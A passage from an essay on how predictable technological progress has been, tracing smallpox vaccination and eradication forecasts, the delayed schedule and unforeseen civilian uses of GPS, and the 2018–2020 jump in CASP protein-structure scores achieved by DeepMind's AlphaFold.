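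No outsider could have forecast this. Nobody in 1796 knew that viruses existed, and according to Works in Progress' *The golden age of vaccine development*, many people thought vaccination worked by using up some nutrient that smallpox needed. Vaccination actually worked because a virus that did people little harm happened to be similar enough to smallpox that immunity to one protected against the other. There were no earlier vaccines to suggest a trend, and the first one did not show anybody how to make a second. The second came from Louis Pasteur's laboratory in France some eighty years later. In the summer of 1879, Pasteur's assistant injected chickens with a neglected culture of chicken cholera, and some of them survived a fresh dose that should have killed them.

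Even Jenner, who was better placed than anyone else, could not have predicted when the discovery would come, because he depended on cowpox turning up at a local dairy. He had been looking into cowpox for about twenty years before he tried it on Phipps, and an 1838 review of *The Life of Edward Jenner, M.D. LL.D. F.R.S. &c* describes him telling a friend, long before that experiment, that he hoped for the "total extinction" of smallpox.

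### How vaccination spread

News of vaccination spread quickly, and so did the practice. Duro-Torrijos (2026), in *Technological resources during the early dissemination of the smallpox vaccine*, quotes a Spanish newspaper that described Jenner's book in March 1799, nine months after it came out. Vaccination reached America in 1799 and France in 1800. On 3 December 1800 a Barcelona doctor began vaccinating in the Catalan town of Puigcerdà with matter from Paris, and Madrid followed in the spring. In Milan, Luigi Sacco vaccinated more than 8,000 children. Active vaccine had reached Bombay by June 1802.

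In May 1801 Jenner, who had an interest in a high figure, put the number of people vaccinated in Britain at 100,000 or more. Doctors had done his full test, exposing people to smallpox after vaccinating them, on far fewer. *Outlines of the History of Variolous Inoculation and Vaccination, with Remarks* gives a little over 6,000 by that year. Parliament was convinced enough to vote him £10,000 in 1802 and another £20,000 in 1807.

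The vaccine was harder to spread than news of it. Farmers knew of cowpox in England, Holstein and Lombardy, but nobody could find it in France, Spain or the Americas. Havana offered 400 pesos to anyone who found it in local cattle, and nobody claimed the money. In Mexico a man infected a cow to collect a 12-peso prize from the Bishop of Puebla, and the leader of Spain's vaccine expedition believed for years that the find was genuine.

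Doctors therefore had to send the fluid over long distances, and it spoiled. It dried and cracked on cotton, and it rusted steel lancets. Fluid carried either way could produce a sore that gave no protection, which was dangerous because the patient felt safe. Fluid pressed between two glass plates and sealed with wax kept well enough to supply Spain, but plates that a Madrid doctor sent to Havana did not work.

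The reliable method was arm-to-arm transfer. Between the seventh and eleventh day after a vaccination, the vaccinator opened the vesicle on the patient's arm and put the fluid straight into the next person. The vaccine could travel any distance this way, as long as someone new who had never had smallpox or cowpox was available every nine days or so.

In 1803 Charles IV of Spain sent the physician Francisco Javier Balmis to carry the vaccine to the Americas by this method. Balmis asked for children between five and eight, most of whom came from foundling homes and orphanages. He vaccinated them two at a time, with several punctures each in case one failed. Twenty-one foundlings crossed the Atlantic in the care of a nurse, Isabel Zendal, according to *The wet nurses of the Hospital Real of Santiago de Compostela*. At two children every eight to ten days, that was enough to keep the vaccine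 going for about three months.

Juan Antonio Melón, a clergyman who edited a farming paper, warned that the chain of children could break if a child fell ill or died, or if a vaccination failed to take. He urged the government to use sealed glass vials from London, and it ordered two dozen. Surgeons in Madrid tried them on seven people, with disappointing results. The chain of children preserved the fluid, but the vials, as Melón's own paper reported in April 1804, did not preserve it well.

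At Caracas, Balmis divided the expedition because an epidemic in Bogotá was not dying down, as the historian Susana Ramírez Martín explains in *The Royal Philanthropic Vaccine Expedition*. The party bound for Peru lost its ship at the mouth of the Magdalena river but saved the children and the vaccine. Balmis went on to Mexico and eventually to Canton, and landed at Lisbon in August 1806. Surgeons of the Spanish navy had vaccinated in parts of Latin America before he arrived, as Pérez Pérez and Vallejo (2023) show in *The Smallpox Vaccine in Latin America*.

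Reluctance slowed the spread too. In Cuba the physician Tomás Romay vaccinated his own children to calm public fears. According to a report of the time, which a medical journal printed together with *Mr. Ring's Case of Angina Pectoris*, the English on St Helena had neglected the vaccine for eight years after Jenner sent it to them, and Balmis had to talk them into using it. Towns that accepted vaccination could still lose the vaccine, because stocks died out repeatedly in the nineteenth century and vaccinators had to start again from a new source. Nobody could say whether a town would keep its chain of vaccinations going after Balmis left, though he could work out how many children a voyage needed.

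### New York, 1947

By the middle of the twentieth century, most of these limits had gone, at least for rich cities. In the 1840s doctors had learned to grow the vaccine on the skin of calves, and in the 1890s they had learned to preserve it with glycerin. In 1947 New York showed how fast a city could vaccinate, after a man who had recently visited Mexico arrived by bus, fell ill and died of smallpox.

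On 4 April, after two more cases, the city's health commissioner, Israel Weinstein, urged New Yorkers to get vaccinated. Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues (2004), in *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947*, report that 6.35 million did so in the 29 days to 2 May, more than 80 per cent of the population. At the peak, from 17 to 21 April, between 500,000 and a million people got vaccinated each day.

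The total may be much too high. Sepkowitz (2004), in *The 1947 Smallpox Vaccination Campaign in New York City, Revisited*, added up the daily figures in The New York Times and got about 2.5 million. On one day the published total rose by nearly a million, although only 200,000 people had received the vaccine that day. But even 2.5 million vaccinations in 29 days is about 86,000 a day.

Smallpox vaccine already existed when New York began its 1947 vaccination campaign, whereas there was no COVID-19 vaccine to hand out in early 2020. Of the first 1.2 million doses in New York, the army and navy gave almost 800,000 and the city's own laboratories about 400,000. Private laboratories supplied only 42,000, far fewer than they had promised. On 16 April the city ran out and turned thousands of people away, but more than a million doses arrived the next day. The pace of vaccination depended on the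 number of doses and vaccinators, and officials could count both, but they did not foresee the shortage.

The mass campaign was probably unnecessary. By 15 April health officials had traced every case to the same source, and they had probably already stopped the outbreak by vaccinating the patients' contacts.

### Forecasts of the end of smallpox

Jenner wrote in 1801 that "the annihilation of the Small-pox" must be the final result of vaccination, and that this was now too obvious to dispute. He was right that it would happen, but he gave no date, and the last natural case came 176 years later.

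For most of that time, nobody planned to eradicate smallpox, and governments did not talk of it. Several European countries made vaccination compulsory and went years without the disease, but travellers could always bring it back. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history published by the World Health Organization (WHO), finds no proposal to eradicate smallpox from a whole region before 1949, when the head of the Pan American health bureau suggested it for the Americas. In 1953 WHO's director-general proposed it for the world. Two years later the World Health Assembly, where member states decide WHO's policy, rejected the idea as unrealistic.

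In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, again proposed eradicating smallpox. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease from circulating at home in 1936, and Zhdanov thought the whole world could do the same within ten years. The Soviet delegation's draft resolution set an earlier deadline of 1962. In 1959 the World Health Assembly voted unanimously for eradication but set no deadline. WHO's staff estimated that vaccinating everyone in the affected countries, about 977 million people, would cost $97.7 million. The planned smallpox budget for 1960 was about $190,000.

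In 1966 the Assembly considered a more serious plan, by D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, and Isao Arita of WHO, scheduled for 1967 to 1976. Its budget needed 58 votes and got 60. WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, thought eradication could not succeed, and staff were later told to keep the ten-year date out of official documents. The regional director for South-East Asia wrote that success there was unlikely in the near future. Henderson himself called the ten-year plan "little more than a theoretical hope" and said that confidence came only in 1975 (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). The last natural case appeared in Merka, Somalia, on 26 October 1977, ten months after the schedule ended.

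The 1966 plan easily passes Mullins's 30 per cent standard. Eradication came nine years after the date in Zhdanov's forecast, which was also for ten years, and 15 years after the date in the Soviet draft. The 1966 planners did not have much better data, and knew so little about where smallpox was that the official history calls their exercise no less speculative than the earlier ones. But unlike Zhdanov, who had counted his ten years from a speech, they had a budget, a staff and a method.

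### What made ten years realistic

Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only people, so once it stopped passing between them it had nowhere else to survive. The Rockefeller Foundation assumed that yellow fever, too, had no animal host when it began a campaign against the disease in 1918, and it expected to clear the Americas in perhaps five years. But monkeys carry yellow fever in the forests, and the campaign failed.

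Smallpox was also easy to see. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, the next chapter of the official history, explains that villagers could recognise the rash as well as doctors could. Only people with the rash passed the disease on, and only to those in close contact with them. Ten to fourteen days passed between one round of cases and the next, so a team had time to isolate the patient and vaccinate the people nearby.

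The tools had also improved. By the 1950s a British laboratory could freeze-dry vaccine so that it survived more than a month at 37°C, and tropical countries no longer needed refrigerators or chains of children to preserve it. The bifurcated needle, which was cheap and held a drop of vaccine in its forked tip, used a quarter of the normal dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and treat 500 people a day, and more than 95 per cent of the vaccinations were successful.

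The original strategy was to vaccinate 80 per cent of the population everywhere, a figure the planners chose because they thought it achievable, not for any epidemiological reason. They also wanted surveillance and containment, in which clinics and hospitals would report cases every week and teams would vaccinate the people around each patient. In eastern Nigeria Bill Foege, a missionary doctor, found that surveillance and containment worked far better than vaccinating everybody, according to *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, a tribute to the programme's director. West Africa had some of the world's highest rates of smallpox and some of its weakest health services, yet it got rid of the disease so quickly that the staff were stunned. Between 1967 and 1973, the number of countries with endemic smallpox fell from 31 to five.

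Surveillance also let managers measure progress by the number of cases, which must reach zero for eradication. The number of vaccinations is a poor measure of how close a country is to that goal. In India officials delayed the weekly reports and sometimes changed them, so 130,000 health workers searched for patients, first in every village and eventually in every house. The early searches found hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. The last case in India occurred little more than 18 months after the first search.

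The eradication programme had many setbacks. When it began in 1967, perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccine intended for it was seriously substandard, and it took until 1973 for all of it to meet the standard. International support came to about 98 million dollars, twice the estimate. Civil war disrupted the work in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, and officials in Somalia hid cases. Other surprises helped. Foege's result meant that teams did not always have to reach the whole population, and Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox with good vaccine alone, before they had any surveillance. The planners were somewhat lucky that the good and bad surprises nearly cancelled out.

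### Malaria

In 1955, the World Health Assembly rejected smallpox eradication and committed WHO to eradicating malaria, and it was wrong about both. The malaria programme had far more money and staff than the smallpox programme. More than 2.5 billion dollars was spent on it between 1957 and 1975, and it had a WHO staff of 500 to 600 specialists, while the smallpox programme never had more than 150. WHO suspended the malaria programme in 1969.

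The malaria programme relied mainly on spraying the insides of houses with DDT to kill mosquitoes, which had worked well in earlier campaigns. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* explains that the planners assumed existing tools were sufficient and one strategy would work everywhere. But some mosquitoes bite outdoors, where the spray does not reach them, and the main African species transmits malaria extremely efficiently. People can carry the parasite without symptoms, and in some forms of malaria it hides in the liver and causes a relapse months or years later, so finding every sick person in a village would still have missed some infections. No safe drug could clear the parasite from whole populations.

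Spraying worked well where conditions suited it. *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands, fairly rich countries, and a few poor ones with seasonal malaria and good health services. The malaria programme left out most of sub-Saharan Africa from the start, so even complete success would not have been global. Insecticide resistance, local opposition and donor fatigue also contributed to its failure.

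The failure made people doubt smallpox eradication too. By 1966 campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed or were failing, and many experts concluded that no disease could be eradicated. Anyone who judged the smallpox plan by that record would have expected it to fail. Zhdanov had compared the diseases themselves and argued in 1958 that smallpox would be much easier to eradicate than any other infectious disease. He was right about this, though the date he predicted was wrong.

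Success with smallpox has since tempted people to overestimate the chances of eradicating other diseases. In 1980, three months after the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, Henderson and the virologist Frank Fenner told a meeting in Washington that no other disease was ready for eradication. The organisers had wanted to choose the next disease to eradicate, and neither man was invited to the many meetings that followed. By 2013 the campaign against guinea worm, the one exception Henderson allowed, was in its 27th year and 13 years past its target date.

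## GPS, a system planned in public whose uses were not foreseen

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of at least 24 American military satellites whose radio signals let a receiver work out its position and the time. The US Defense Department approved it in December 1973 and planned to have all 24 satellites working by August 1985, but the air force did not declare the system fully operational until April 1995. Government auditors published reports on it every year from 1977 to 1980, so outsiders could follow its schedule far more easily than they could have followed the atomic bomb's. It was fairly clear early on that GPS would work, but much less clear when it would be ready, and hardly anyone foresaw the uses that would follow.

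### Four signals and four unknowns

Each satellite broadcasts its position and a long coded pattern, timed by its onboard clock. The receiver generates the same pattern and shifts its copy until the two match. The shift is the time the signal took to arrive, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

The distance to one satellite places the receiver on a sphere around that satellite. Two spheres meet in a circle, and a third cuts that circle at two points, one of which is usually far out in space. Three satellites would therefore be enough if the receiver's clock agreed with theirs. But light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a clock error of that size would make every distance wrong by 300 kilometres.

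A fourth satellite solves the problem. The receiver's clock error is the same for every signal it measures at a given moment, so it adds only one unknown, and one more measurement is enough to find it. For each satellite i,

ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + cb

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. Four satellites give four equations, which the receiver solves for its three coordinates and b. Because it solves for b, the receiver needs only a cheap quartz clock and can also calculate the correct time.

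The same method cannot correct the satellites' clocks, because each has its own error and every extra satellite would add an unknown along with its equation. The satellites need clocks that stay accurate between corrections from the ground, which the designers planned to send once a day. In 1969 the navy launched a quartz clock that it hoped would be stable to about one part in a hundred billion. At that rate a clock is off by nearly a millionth of a second after a day, which makes the measured distance wrong by about 260 metres. Atomic clocks, which keep time by the natural frequency of atoms such as rubidium or caesium, could do better, but when the air force was planning its system nobody had yet flown one built to withstand the radiation in orbit.

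### From Sputnik to a single programme

Satellite navigation began by accident. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and William Guier and George Weiffenbach of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tuned in to its radio signal. One of them brought in a tape recorder to keep anything they might want, with "nothing yet specifically in mind", according to *Genesis of Satellite Navigation*. The signal's frequency dropped as the satellite went past, as the pitch of a siren does. They found that this change, known as the Doppler shift, was enough to calculate the whole orbit from a single pass. Their colleague Frank McClure then pointed out that someone who already knew the orbit could use the shift to find their own position.

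The navy used this idea to build Transit, a system that gave missile submarines their position and was fully operational by 1964. Parkinson and Powers, in *The Origins of GPS, and the Pioneers Who Launched the System*, describe its limits. A submarine got a fix only every few hours, and each one took 10 to 16 minutes. Transit gave no altitude, and a vessel that misjudged its speed by one knot got its position wrong by about 370 metres. These limits made it impractical for aircraft.

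By the late 1960s the navy and the air force were working on rival successors. The navy's Timation project put accurate clocks into orbit. The air force's Project 621B worked out the four-satellite method in a study that remained secret until 1979. The project then tested the method in New Mexico with transmitters on the ground and on a balloon, and located receivers to within 5 metres. The navy laboratory's patented method needed an atomic clock in every receiver, and Parkinson and Powers argue that this would have made cheap receivers impossible.

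Parkinson directed the GPS programme, and the article is partly a reply to Roger Easton, who ran Timation and said GPS was essentially the same system. *The Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study by the research organisation RAND for the White House, describes GPS as a compromise between air force and navy designs. The signal came from the air force, the orbits were higher versions of the navy's, and only the navy had tested clocks in satellites.

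The Defense Department ordered the services to merge their work in April 1973 and put the air force in charge. In August a review council rejected the air force's own design. Parkinson's team drew up a joint design at the Pentagon over the Labor Day weekend, and the department approved it on 14 December without significant changes.

The navy's clock technology, which the team had judged low-risk, was less mature than they thought. The temperature of a navy test satellite launched in 1974 varied so much that nobody could measure how well its rubidium clocks performed. A hardened caesium clock on the fourth GPS satellite failed after 12 hours in December 1978. But Rockwell, which built the satellites, had developed a rubidium clock as a backup, and it was ready for the first launch, which the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) dates to 22 February 1978. The caesium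 clocks worked well from the fifth satellite on.

### A date that kept moving

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, compared the original schedule with later ones in *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1978) and *The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1979). The table adds the date that the White House gave in 1983 and compares each forecast with 27 April 1995.

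| Forecast made | Expected date | Late by |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | 24 satellites by August 1985 | 9 years 8 months |
| November 1977 | 24 satellites by December 1985 | 9 years 4 months |
| October 1978 | 24 satellites by September 1986 | 8 years 7 months |
| September 1983 | Operational in 1988 | More than 6 years |

The first delays were technical. Receivers and the ground control station fell behind schedule. Subcontractors, who did about 60 per cent of the work on the satellites, delivered parts late, and Rockwell found poor workmanship in some of them. One study put the chance of three successful launches in a row at only 53 per cent, though four satellites reached orbit in 1978. By that October, technical problems had moved the completion date back 13 months.

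Budget cuts caused the next delay. In 1979 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut about 500 million dollars, or 30 per cent, from the budget for 1981 to 1986, and the programme reduced its plan from 24 satellites to 18. Its funding was removed from the budgets for 1980 to 1982 until the same office restored it. Pace and colleagues explain that no single military service wanted to pay for a support system they would all use. By 1983 the official date was 1988.

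The GPS programme had planned to use Delta rockets, but around 1979 it switched to the space shuttle because the Defense Department had made that its main launcher. The shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986. The accident delayed the next satellites by 24 months, and the programme went back to Delta rockets. In 1988 it also went back to 24 satellites, because a system of 18 did not perform well enough. According to a National Academies timeline, the first of the new series went up in February 1989 and the last on 26 June 1993. The air force waited nearly two more years before declaring the system complete.

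The forecasts did not improve as the insiders learned more. The forecast made in 1973 was wrong by 83 per cent of its lead time and the one made in October 1978 by 108 per cent, so both fail Mullins's 30 per cent standard by a wide margin. The engineers had learned a great deal about clocks and satellites between the two forecasts, but most of the later delay came from budgets and a shuttle accident.

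When GPS arrived also depends on what the user needed. Surveyors used it well before it was complete because they could schedule their measurements for times when enough satellites were overhead. American troops used it to navigate the desert in the 1991 Gulf War. Airline pilots had to wait longer because they need a reliable signal at every moment.

The programme's cost estimate rose from 814 million dollars in 1973 to 1,745 million in early 1978. GAO noted that the 1978 estimate excluded receivers, replacement satellites and shuttle launches, and that including them raised the total to more than 4.25 billion dollars before inflation. By 1995 the government had spent over 10 billion, more than twelve times the 1973 estimate. US consumer prices more than doubled between 1978 and 1995, so GAO's total may not have been far off.

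The design hardly changed between the 1973 plan and the finished system of 1995, which still had 24 satellites, atomic clocks, twelve-hour orbits and separate civilian and military signals. GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980) reports that tests had already shown GPS to be more accurate than any existing navigation system. An outsider could therefore have described GPS quite accurately fifteen years before it was finished. But the air force tried several times to cancel it, so the outsider could not have been sure it would be finished, and its completion looks more foreseeable now than it was then.

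GPS projects still run late. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst and former air force officer, reported that a new ground control system was due by the end of 2025. According to New Space Economy, the Space Force cancelled it in April 2026 after years of delays and rising costs.

### What the military expected

In the 1970s, planners wanted GPS to replace some of the armed forces' many existing navigation systems and to make weapons more accurate. The Defense Department expected about 27,000 military users: almost all aircraft and ships, and some land forces.

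GAO could not trace these users to particular missions. The services were slow to commit to GPS, partly because they often preferred equipment that did not rely on an outside signal. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, had been expected to take 600 of the first 1,000 low-cost receivers but decided not to install them. A senior official told the Senate that GPS could save more than 200 million dollars a year, but the department could not produce documents to support this. *Impact of NAVSTAR Global Positioning System on Military Plans for Navigation*, a defence study (Cheilek and Seymour), gave only a very wide range for how long the system would take to pay for itself.

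The estimate of 27,000 was much too low. In 1995 Pace and colleagues expected GPS to be in use on 17,000 military aircraft and in 60,000 portable receivers by the turn of the century, 77,000 in all. Most of the difference came from soldiers and vehicles. The receivers that soldiers tested in the late 1970s weighed 25 pounds (11 kilograms), and few people would have expected every unit to want one. During the Gulf crisis the forces rushed to buy more than 10,000 commercial sets because they did not have enough of their own.

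### Civilian access and the Korean airliner

The planners also expected civilians to use GPS. The navy had opened Transit to civilians in 1967, and merchant ships and yachts had quickly adopted it. The 1973 GPS design included a free civilian signal. GAO's *Should NAVSTAR Be Used for Civil Navigation* (1979) estimated that area navigation, which lets aircraft fly direct routes instead of going from beacon to beacon, could save civil aviation about $780 million a year by 1984. GPS was one way to provide area navigation.

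On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it became operational. The Defense Department had already announced civilian access in 1981, though many histories say the White House statement opened the system to the public. Weeden found no directive that changed the policy, and former officials could not recall one. The statement made GPS famous, and officials cited it for years when arguing for civilian interests.

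Engineers had predicted errors of about 100 metres from the civilian signal, but in tests the errors were only 20 to 30 metres. The government worried that enemies would use the signal too, so it deliberately added a random error, called selective availability, which reduced civilian accuracy to about 100 metres.

Civilian users found a way round the deliberate error in GPS signals. A fixed receiver that knows its exact position can measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By the mid-1990s the Department of Transportation was planning satellites that would broadcast corrections to the whole country, so one part of the government was paying to undo what another part was doing. In March 1996 President Clinton announced that the error would end within ten years. The Defense Department switched it off in May 2000, which surprised many officials.

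### Forecasts of the market

By 1995 companies were selling enough receivers to attempt a forecast. An association of American manufacturers combined its members' private estimates of world sales, which Pace and colleagues published:

| Use | Sales in 1993 (million dollars) | Forecast for 2000 (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Car navigation | 100 | 3,000 |
| Phones and other consumer devices | 45 | 2,250 |
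| Surveying and mapping | 100 | 630 |
| Aviation | 40 | 375 |
| Shipping and boating | 80 | 160 |
| Military | 30 | 130 |
| All uses, including those not listed | 510 | 8,470 |

Ships, aircraft and the armed forces, the users the government had built GPS for, accounted for 29 per cent of sales in 1993 and would account for 8 per cent in 2000. These companies already expected phones and cars to be the biggest markets, although Weeden is right that nobody in 1996 could have known that hundreds of millions of people would one day carry smartphones. The companies had private sales data and were looking only five years ahead, while the planners of the 1970s were looking twenty years ahead and had no civilian sales.

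Even so, the industry disagreed widely about prices. American manufacturers expected a surveying receiver to cost 5,000 dollars in 2000, while a Japanese survey implied 60,000. For car navigation, the American figure was 600 dollars and the Japanese figure 1,500. Pace and colleagues caution that the two surveys may have defined the products differently.

Later forecasts were larger. The National Academies put the market at over 2 billion dollars and expected it to pass 30 billion within ten years. Invention & Technology's *Where Am I?* quoted a projection of 68 billion a year by 2010 for civilian uses alone. The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to judge because they cover different things and because statistics often don't count a receiver inside a phone or a truck as a GPS sale. The industry's 1995 forecast, at its own expected price of 250 dollars, implies about nine million consumer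 devices sold in 2000. More than a billion receivers were in use by 2010, according to Parkinson and Powers.

### What the uses depended on

Car navigation shows why demand for GPS was so hard to predict. Japanese drivers bought 53,000 units in 1992 and 159,000 in 1993, while Americans bought very few. Most Japanese roads have no names and the postal numbers are out of sequence, so even taxi drivers struggle to find an unfamiliar address. Japan also had digital maps of all its roads, while the United States had them only for California and a few cities. A forecaster would have needed to know about street names and maps as well as satellites.

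A leading manufacturer told Pace and colleagues that price mattered more than accuracy to most buyers. The cost of car units was falling by about 30 per cent a year, a trend that a forecaster could extend. But the price at which people would buy differed from country to country, and it was lower in America than in Japan. Ending the deliberate error in the signal in 2000 helped, and Weeden credits it and the boom in information technology with a burst of new products. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Japanese drivers had bought hundreds of thousands of units before then.

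The Defense Department could plan the satellites because it controlled the design and, eventually, the money. It did not control the price of receivers, and it could not schedule the digital maps, mobile networks and phones that other people were inventing. GPS needed these just as the laser needed optical fibre. A slow, public and well-documented programme can therefore deliver roughly the product its planners described and still have consequences they could not have predicted.

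One of the largest uses of GPS is timing. A receiver has to calculate its own clock error to find its position, so it also gives its owner the time almost as accurately as an atomic clock. By 1995 the telephone company AT&T was using GPS to synchronise the 16 main nodes of its network. Mobile networks now use it to keep their signals synchronised, and financial firms use it for timing too. Weeden thinks timing is probably worth more to the economy than navigation. A 2019 study sponsored by the US government roughly estimated the total benefit of GPS to the country at 1.4 trillion dollars.

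Few people who depend on this time signal know that they do. In 2007 the navy accidentally jammed GPS in San Diego, knocking out mobile phone service and a hospital's system for paging doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GPS is getting an $8-billion upgrade* (2010). In 2025 the US communications regulator asked the public how it could encourage alternatives to GPS.

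## Protein structure prediction, a measured field that still saw a jump

The GPS programme had a published schedule and missed it by almost ten years. Protein structure prediction, the attempt to work out a protein's shape by computer, had no schedule, but since 1994 researchers had tested their methods against each other every two years and published the scores, so anyone could plot the trend. In 2020 the best score on the hardest proteins was about 29 points out of 100 higher than in the previous contest, which surprised even people who had plotted the trend.

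### Why shapes are hard to calculate

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, in an order that a gene specifies. The chain folds up by itself, and its shape largely determines what the protein does. According to *Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* (Kahn, 2025), the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that the genetic sequence alone should determine the shape. If so, a computer could work out the shape from the sequence, which is easy to obtain. Finding the shape by experiment, such as X-ray crystallography, is slow and expensive and often fails. By 2020 experimenters had solved about 180,000 structures.

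In the early 1950s Linus Pauling used geometry to work out regular patterns within proteins, and people expected similar reasoning to explain whole proteins. But the first complete structures were astonishingly irregular, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

A chain can fold in more ways than there are atoms in the universe, so no computer can try them all. A program can instead start from one shape and keep adjusting it to lower its energy, because proteins normally settle into low-energy states. This had some success with small proteins but not with large ones. Using a relative's known structure as a template worked better, because proteins with a common ancestor keep much the same shape even after their sequences have become very different. When no relative's structure was known, modellers had little information to work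 from.

### The contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some of them may have "predicted" structures they already knew. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet released, and give participating teams only the sequences. Independent assessors compare the teams' models with the experimental structures without knowing who submitted each model.

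The main score is the GDT, or global distance test. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its true position. The score is the average of four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A model scores 90, for example, if 70 per cent of its amino acids are within 1 ångström, 92 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all within 8.

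Lupas and colleagues, who were assessors in 2020, describe a score of about 20 as largely random, 50 as the right overall fold and 70 as an accurate one. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as large as experimental errors, according to the organisers' press notes in the International Union of Crystallography's *DeepMind and CASP14*. Lupas and colleagues put the point where models match experiments at 95, so 90 is a rough boundary.

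### A long plateau and a clue in the sequences

The organisers sort proteins by difficulty. The hardest, known as free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative of known structure. The best results on them were:

| Contest | Best score on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| 1994 | About 20, essentially random |
| 1996–2002 | Some gains, mostly on small proteins |
| 2004–2012 | Roughly flat |
| 2014 | Slight rise |
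| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 | About 58 |
| 2020 | 87 |

The 2016 and 2018 figures are averages from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blog post based on an analysis by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who competed in 2018. The 2020 figure is a median that DeepMind reported and jmersh quotes in *AlphaFold at CASP14*. Some years' proteins are harder than others, so small differences between years mean little.

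After the second contest, The New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Better search tools then improved predictions for proteins that had distant relatives of known structure, but from 2002 overall progress largely stopped for more than a decade. Lupas and colleagues recall that some in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

Progress resumed with an old idea. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together, so researchers can look for contacts by comparing the same protein across thousands of species. They had considered this since the first contests, but the early results were poor. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even though they are far apart. From around 2010, new methods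 considered all the pairs at once and could separate direct contacts from indirect ones.

The new methods needed many related sequences, and most of the hard proteins in 2014 had few, so the scores barely moved. In 2016 the scores rose substantially. By then Jinbo Xu's group had shown that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, could predict contacts much more accurately from the same data. In 2016 the best team's most confident contact predictions on the hardest targets were right 47 per cent of the time. Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues found in *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* that the figure passed 70 per cent in 2018.

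### The newcomer

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, first entered in 2018 with a system called AlphaFold. It won, though it had the best model for only about a third of the proteins. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had the best model for 88 of 97 proteins. Its median score across all proteins was 92.4, and it scored above 90 on about two-thirds of them. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored over 80, while the next best models scored below 60.

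The assessors saw these models months before the announcement, under the label "group 427". At a meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas's laboratory could test the models on a protein whose X-ray data it had been unable to interpret for almost a decade. X-ray data lack part of the information needed to build a structure, but a sufficiently accurate model can supply it. The group's models scored around 80, and with them the laboratory solved the structure easily. The next best models scored about 55 and had the right overall fold, but they were poor starting points.

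### How many contests' worth?

AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, estimated that AlphaFold's first result represented about 1.8 contests' worth of progress at the average rate between 2012 and 2016. The best score rose by about 18 points in 2018, so that average rate was about 10 points a contest. Other baselines give very different estimates.

| Baseline | Points per contest | The 2018 jump (18 points) | The 2020 jump (29 points) |
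|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2016 | 1.8 | 10 contests (20 years) | 16 contests (32 years) |
| 2012–2016 | 10 | 1.8 contests (4 years) | 2.9 contests (6 years) |
| 1994–2018 | 3.2 | — | 9 contests (18 years) |
| 2016–2018 | 18 | — | 1.6 contests (3 years) |

Against the flat years before 2012, when the rate was close to zero, either jump would be worth an almost unlimited number of contests.

The recent baselines are the fairest way to judge whether a forecaster should have been surprised, because by 2018 everyone in the field knew that the sequences held a new source of information. But they are based on very few contests, and AlQuraishi warned readers not to trust the 1.8 too much. A rate of 10 points a contest implies a score of about 20 in 2012, no better than random. That year's proteins may have been unusually hard, in which case the baseline is too steep and both jumps were larger than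 they appear against it.

Points are also harder to gain near the top of the scale. The gap between the best score and 100 shrank by 30 per cent in 2018, from 60 points to 42, and by 69 per cent in 2020, from 42 to 13. The second improvement was 1.6 times as large as the first in points, but more than three times as large on a logarithmic scale. AlphaFold's 2018 result was strong but within a rising trend, while AlphaFold 2's result in 2020 was a jump by nearly any measure.

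### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

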